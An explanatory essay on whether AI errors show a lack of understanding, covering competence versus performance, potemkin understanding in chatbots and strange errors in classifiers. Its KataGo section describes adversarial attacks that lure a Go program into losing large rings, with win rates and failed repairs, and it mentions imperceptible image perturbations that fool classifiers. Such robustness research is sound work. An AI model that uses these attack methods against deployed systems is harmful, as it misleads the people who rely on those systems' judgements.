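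How well this division works depends on the rule used to make it. If the X-ray system is as confident about children's scans as about adults', a hospital that divides the work by confidence will leave the children's scans to the system. Dividing the scans by age would work better, but the hospital can do that only if someone has already discovered that age affects the system's accuracy.

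## From errors to judgements about understanding

A doctor who catches an X-ray system misreading a child's lungs may conclude that it doesn't really understand X-rays. A colleague may reply that anything that outperforms radiologists must understand them, and that everyone makes occasional mistakes. Although they agree about the system's record and that it made an error, they disagree about what caused the error and perhaps about what understanding is.

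### Performance, capability and understanding

A system performs well if it gets the right answers on the cases someone has tried. It has a capability if it would succeed reliably on a whole class of cases, including untried ones. A score of 98% on adults' scans is good performance and fair evidence that the system is capable of reading adults' scans, but hardly any evidence that it is capable of reading children's.

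Understanding is different from capability. A pocket calculator can multiply, but few people would say it understands multiplication. A radiologist without their glasses may understand X-rays but be unable to read one. People who argue about whether AI understands something usually mean one of three things by "understanding".

One account defines understanding as using a concept correctly across varied cases. On this account, someone understands pneumonia if they can recognise it in old and young patients, describe it, and say how a scan showing it would have to change to look clear. This account is the easiest to test and the closest to equating understanding with capability.

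Understanding can mean grasping why an answer is right. One doctor diagnoses pneumonia from a white patch on the scan, knowing that fluid in the lung blocks X-rays. Another diagnoses it when the scan comes from a certain portable machine, having noticed that most of that machine's scans show pneumonia. Both may be right equally often until the hospital moves the machine, but only the first understands the diagnosis. Asking for an explanation is an imperfect test of understanding, because a chatbot can give one that played no part in its answer.

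**An internal model of the subject.** The question here is whether the system contains something that mirrors the structure of a chest and uses it to reach its answers. Researchers can look for such a model inside a neural network, but finding one doesn't show how complete it is.

The same system can count as understanding under one of these accounts but not another. For example, an X-ray system might have an excellent internal model of adult chests but fail the test of varied cases because it misreads children's X-rays.

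### Two arguments from the same error

The doctor's reasoning, which we can call the argument from error, goes like this:

1. Whoever understands this task would not make this mistake.
2. The system made this mistake.
3. Therefore, the system does not understand the task.

The colleague's is the argument from success:

1. The system beats experts at this task.
2. Its rare errors are slips.
3. Therefore, the system understands the task.

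The argument from error is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. The second premise is false if the doctor misread the scan or someone typed in the wrong age. The first premise is false even of people, since a tired radiologist can miss something obvious. The doctor could repair it by saying that someone who understands the task would make this mistake only as a slip. But then the argument needs a further premise, that this mistake was not a slip. That premise is an attribution, and the doctor has to know that the failure was not due to chance before concluding anything about understanding.

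The evidence for the first premise also comes from people. Perhaps no radiologist who understands X-rays would miss this pneumonia, but it is human projection to assume that a machine that misses it lacks understanding.

The argument from success is valid only with the added premise that nothing could beat experts and err only by slips without understanding the task. That is plausible for people, who rarely have the memory or speed to succeed without understanding. But a machine might have memorised the answers, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with some programming problems.

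The colleague's second premise is also an attribution, in this case to chance, but the rarity of the errors does not support it. The X-ray system could misread half of children's scans and still rarely err, because few of the scans it reads are of children.

Both arguments also leave "the task" vague. If the system fails on most new children's scans, the doctor can reasonably say that it does not understand children's scans. The doctor would need more evidence to say that it does not understand X-rays in general.

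The experiments on errors and trust by Dietvorst, Dreyfuss, Anthis and their colleagues measured bets, bids and expectations of right answers, not ratings of understanding. Goulas and colleagues asked teachers to rate a grader's ability, but without telling them that the grade was wrong. These results therefore can't show whether people who attribute an error to a capability gap are more likely to deny understanding than people who attribute it to chance. Researchers could test this directly by showing everyone the same error, then telling half of them that the system got that case right on nine of ten reruns and the other half that it failed on nine of ten similar cases. They would then ask everyone whether the system understands the task.

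### Competence and performance

The idea that a slip can coexist with understanding has a long history in linguistics. Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a person's underlying knowledge of a language, from performance, which is what the person says or understands on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". People also get lost in long sentences with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know all the grammar involved. But an English speaker who can't follow Mandarin lacks that underlying knowledge.

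Firestone, a psychologist, wants researchers to apply the same distinction to machines. He points out that psychologists already apply it to infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists instead showed infants objects that rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The infants stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, so they did know something about gravity even though they dropped their toys.

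He describes several experiments that did something similar for image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Engineers can often make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog by changing the picture so slightly that people see no difference. Human eyes may just be too blurry to pick up the change, even though the mistake looks like a sign of a profound difference between human and machine vision. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of the classifiers, the changes needed to fool them became visible, and people who glimpsed the altered pictures also took the cat for a dog.

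In another experiment, Zhou and Firestone used patterns that look meaningless to people but that a classifier confidently labels "crossword puzzle" or "armadillo". The classifier has to choose from a fixed list, so it cannot answer "black and white stripes". When people had to choose from a few of the same labels, they agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict. That makes some of its answers less bizarre, although people could still disagree with it often.

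One objection is that the distinction can excuse any failure. Whatever the X-ray system gets wrong, its defenders can say that it knew the answer but something prevented it from giving that answer. A claim of hidden competence is worthless if no error could count against it.

Anyone who calls an error a slip is making a claim that can be tested. If chance caused the error, the system should usually succeed on reruns and variants of the same case. If a constraint caused it, the system should succeed once someone removes the constraint. OpenAI's explanation of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor play at puzzle games passed this kind of test when new memory settings raised the model's score.

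Other excuses have failed when tested. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, which might be because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone gives an example for machines. In one experiment, nine image classifiers learned to judge whether one shape was inside another, but did little or no better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. People find both tasks easy. He considers this a deep difference, since none of the usual excuses seems to explain it.

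However, removing a constraint can be hard to distinguish from teaching. Many classifiers call a cat with an elephant's skin texture an elephant. After researchers retrained them on pictures in which texture did not indicate the object, they used shape and answered "cat". Firestone concludes that the classifiers could already use shape but did not need to. The result shows that they could *learn* to use shape, but they may not have been able to before the retraining, just as a student who passes an exam after a term of lessons may not have understood the subject at the start. Removing a constraint is a more convincing test when the system itself stays the same, as it did when OpenAI changed the settings around Sol.

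People can also make the opposite mistake and hold machines to a standard that humans don't meet. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation", which means scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. If the doctor excuses a colleague's slips as lapses in performance rather than gaps in competence, they should be ready to do the same for the system when it passes the same tests.

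### KataGo and the rings

The board game Go is an unusually clear case, because nobody can dispute who won. Players take turns placing black and white stones, and capture a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, is much stronger than the best human players.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program purely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then captures it. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting that plays well above the level of the best humans. Giving KataGo more time helped only a little. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50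 games.

KataGo typically put its own chance of winning above 99% for most of a lost game. It often changed its estimate only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

The adversary is bad at Go. *Human games* describes how one of the researchers, a novice, beat it convincingly. Its trick is simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

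Before 2022, the argument from success would have seemed very strong for KataGo. Professionals had used the program since 2019 to practise and to analyse games, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness. Someone who saw KataGo misjudge a ring during those years could easily have called it a slip. The errors were rare because the positions that produced them were rare. Large rings that are not already safe for other reasons arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, according to an estimate that KataGo's developer, David Wu, apparently posted in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*.

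The argument from error is much stronger. KataGo lost, so the mistake was real. KataGo made it in game after game, against human opponents as well as the adversary, so the mistake was not a slip. Other top Go programs share the weakness. Amateurs avoid the mistake easily, so the premise that someone who understands the position would not make it is also plausible.

That justifies the conclusion that KataGo does not understand whether large rings are safe, but not the broader conclusion that it does not understand Go. A novice beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. If winning showed who understood the game better, the novice would understand it better than the professionals. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) makes a related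 distinction between superhuman play, which beats people or strong programs, and perfect play, which means choosing an optimal move from every legal position.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

If KataGo's only problem had been that it had never seen such rings, some practice should have fixed it. The researchers had already fixed a different weakness, which an earlier adversary exploited by getting KataGo to end the game too soon. After they added a rule about when KataGo could pass, that adversary lost all 1,000 games.

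From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from this programme and two repairs of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's kind was to blame. New or retrained adversaries beat all of them:

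| Repair | Positions searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| **None (original KataGo)** | 4,096 | 97% |
| **Practice with rings, May 2023 network** | 4,096 | 47% |
| **Practice with rings, December 2023 network** | 4,096 | 65% |
| **Practice with rings, May 2024 network** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Different kind of network** | 65,536 | 78% |

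The researchers spent different amounts of computing on each attack, so the percentages can't be used to rank the repairs. The repairs generally made attacks harder to find, and one new adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round version at a low search setting won only 4% at a higher one. The newest network in the table is more than two years old, so current versions may do better.

The way the repaired programs failed matters most for the argument about understanding. They learned to beat the rings they had practised against, then lost to rings of a slightly different size or with different stones inside. According to Tseng and colleagues, people find these variants about equally easy to handle, and players can easily explain the defence to a novice. If understanding a concept means using it correctly across varied cases, the programs had learned some examples without understanding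 the concept.

The evidence is less clear on the internal-model account. Tseng and colleagues write that the programs "fail to represent" ring shapes. But Wang and colleagues compared the original KataGo network's activity on a ring with its activity after one stone was changed to break the ring, and found a clear difference in a few places deep in the network. That difference may reflect the ring itself or just a mistaken assessment that the group was safe.

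The comment attributed to Wu suggests that the mistake could arise because large rings are rare. Judging them correctly probably takes a more complicated method than judging other groups, and training on so few examples did little to teach the network that method. The network handles small rings well, and these are common in Go.

The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats, and could consult the copy's network while planning its moves. Nobody has tested a human champion this way, and doing so might expose strange weaknesses in people too. It is therefore reasonable to object to using the test to compare how robust people and programs are in general. But the adversary's advantages explain only how researchers found this particular mistake, not why KataGo made it. Pelrine could provoke the same mistake in ordinary games, and weak players avoid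 it.

### Potemkin understanding

Unlike KataGo, chatbots can explain themselves very well, which makes their mistakes more puzzling. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it acknowledged that the word didn't rhyme.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that such cases undermine the use of human exams to test AI. A few questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one good question will reveal the mistake.

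The researchers put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that says whether each possible example x is valid (1) or not (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions S for which the following holds for every interpretation that a human might have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets the keystone questions right must have understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the keystone questions right but applies the concept wrongly somewhere else. The name refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors. Keystone questions for people are valid tests of AI only if AI misunderstands concepts in the same ways people do.

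To look for potemkins, the researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, with a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they still misclassified about 27% of examples and failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit one.

The researchers also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge which it was. Results for four of the models were:

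| Model | Misclassified | Failed to produce | Failed to edit | Contradicted itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 29% | 38% | 36% | 7% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

(The published figures for misclassification and self-contradiction are twice as high, because the researchers scaled them so that guessing would score 100%.)

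These failures are far too common to dismiss as occasional slips. They are a serious problem for anyone who infers that a model can use a concept because it can define it well. For several reasons, it is less certain that they show a lack of understanding.

The framework treats people and models differently. It describes a person by a fixed interpretation (their competence) and a model by its actual answers (its performance). If the framework is taken literally, a single wrong answer is enough for f ≠ f*, so a system that answers 98% of questions correctly and fails at random on the rest would have potemkin understanding of nearly everything. People who can define a haiku also sometimes miscount syllables. The researchers give examples of errors that they say no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people who give a correct definition fail the same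 tasks.

A definition may also be too weak a keystone, since students can memorise one. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this and simulated requiring a model to also classify some examples correctly before getting credit. This made only a modest difference to whether models then answered ten more questions correctly. That is a good reply, but ten questions is a demanding standard, since a system that is right 98% of the time would get all ten right on only 82% of attempts.

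GPT-4o's poem shows why competence matters. The model recognised that its word didn't rhyme, which suggests that it knew what a rhyme was but failed to use that knowledge while writing. It might have succeeded if it could have thought first and corrected its draft. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason at length before answering, gives a rough test of this explanation. R1 was no better than V3 at producing examples and was worse at editing them, so a lack of time to think does not seem to have been the problem for these models.

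R1 did contradict itself much less, and so did OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, at about 2%. If a model is often wrong but rarely contradicts itself, it may have a stable misunderstanding, like the person who thinks haikus have 5, 8 and 5 syllables. Some of its apparent errors may also be disputed cases. For example, experts judged whether Reddit posts showed particular psychological biases, and a model's different answer could be defensible.

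In a more general test, however, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then marked the answers. In one case, Claude asked how two people were related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins", then marked that answer wrong. On this test, o3-mini's marking was wrong or inconsistent 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. The researchers argue that any such disagreement reveals a misunderstanding in either the answer or the marking. It could also be a chance failure in either one, which repeated attempts would help to rule out.

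The newest models here are the reasoning models of early 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. The results for those reasoning models are too mixed to reliably predict how often current models misapply a concept they can define.

### Errors that no human would make

The argument from error is most tempting when a mistake is bizarre. The philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, define a strange error as one that results from something in the input that people can't see or would consider irrelevant, and that people who knew the right answer would find radically wrong. In their best-known example, researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda, and a classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Strange errors also occur with unaltered photographs.

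They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger looks at photographs and says which ones show cubes. He is nearly always right, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thinks this should make us doubt that Roger's other beliefs about cubes are well justified, even though his error rate is very low.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs apply this to medicine. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 of 1,000 judgements and an AI in 990, and they disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the AI's lower error rate doesn't settle which judgement is better justified, because the nature and size of the errors matter too. We can ignore these with a human expert, since we make the same sorts of errors ourselves and know roughly what to expect.

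They are right that an error rate doesn't measure how bad the errors are. But the chemotherapy example suits their purpose poorly because the answer is either yes or no, and they admit it is unclear whether a mistake on such a question can be radical. If the AI and the expert make independent errors and this patient resembles the ones in their records, the AI is right in about 84% of their disagreements, however odd its errors are.

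Strange errors give the doctor a reason to question whether the patient resembles the earlier patients. If something invisible in a photograph can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon, then a scan could contain something the doctor can't see that makes it a kind of case on which the AI has never succeeded.

A strange error may not mean that a machine lacks understanding. Rathkopf and Heinrichs explain such errors by a difference in how people and machines arrange concepts. For people, an elephant is close to a hippopotamus, so confusing the two is an understandable mistake. A machine may order the possibilities so differently that "hippopotamus" is its second choice for a cube. This explanation suggests that the machine has some organised, though alien, grasp of the subject.

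The claim that a system "understands differently" needs to be tested, or it could become as convenient an excuse as "it was a slip". If a system organises a subject in its own way, it should succeed consistently on cases that it groups as similar. Firestone describes an experiment that comes close to this test. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses when the piece is below a certain size. Classifiers' accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces, which seemed to show that they recognised objects in a fundamentally different way. But researchers had chosen the pieces to suit people. When they chose pieces to suit the classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy collapsed just as sharply, so the machines were using different parts of the picture in a similar way.

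KataGo's failure with rings is harder to defend as a different kind of understanding. The rules of Go determine whether a ring is captured, so KataGo's confidence in those positions is wrong however its concepts are arranged.

One could avoid the problem by using only systems that make no strange errors. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider doing this by limiting how far a system's answers may stray from the truth. They argue that no amount of testing can prove that a system will never exceed the limit, and that hospitals might have to reject an accurate system in favour of one that makes more mistakes of a familiar kind. A wrong diagnosis that any doctor might have made can harm a patient as much as a bizarre one.
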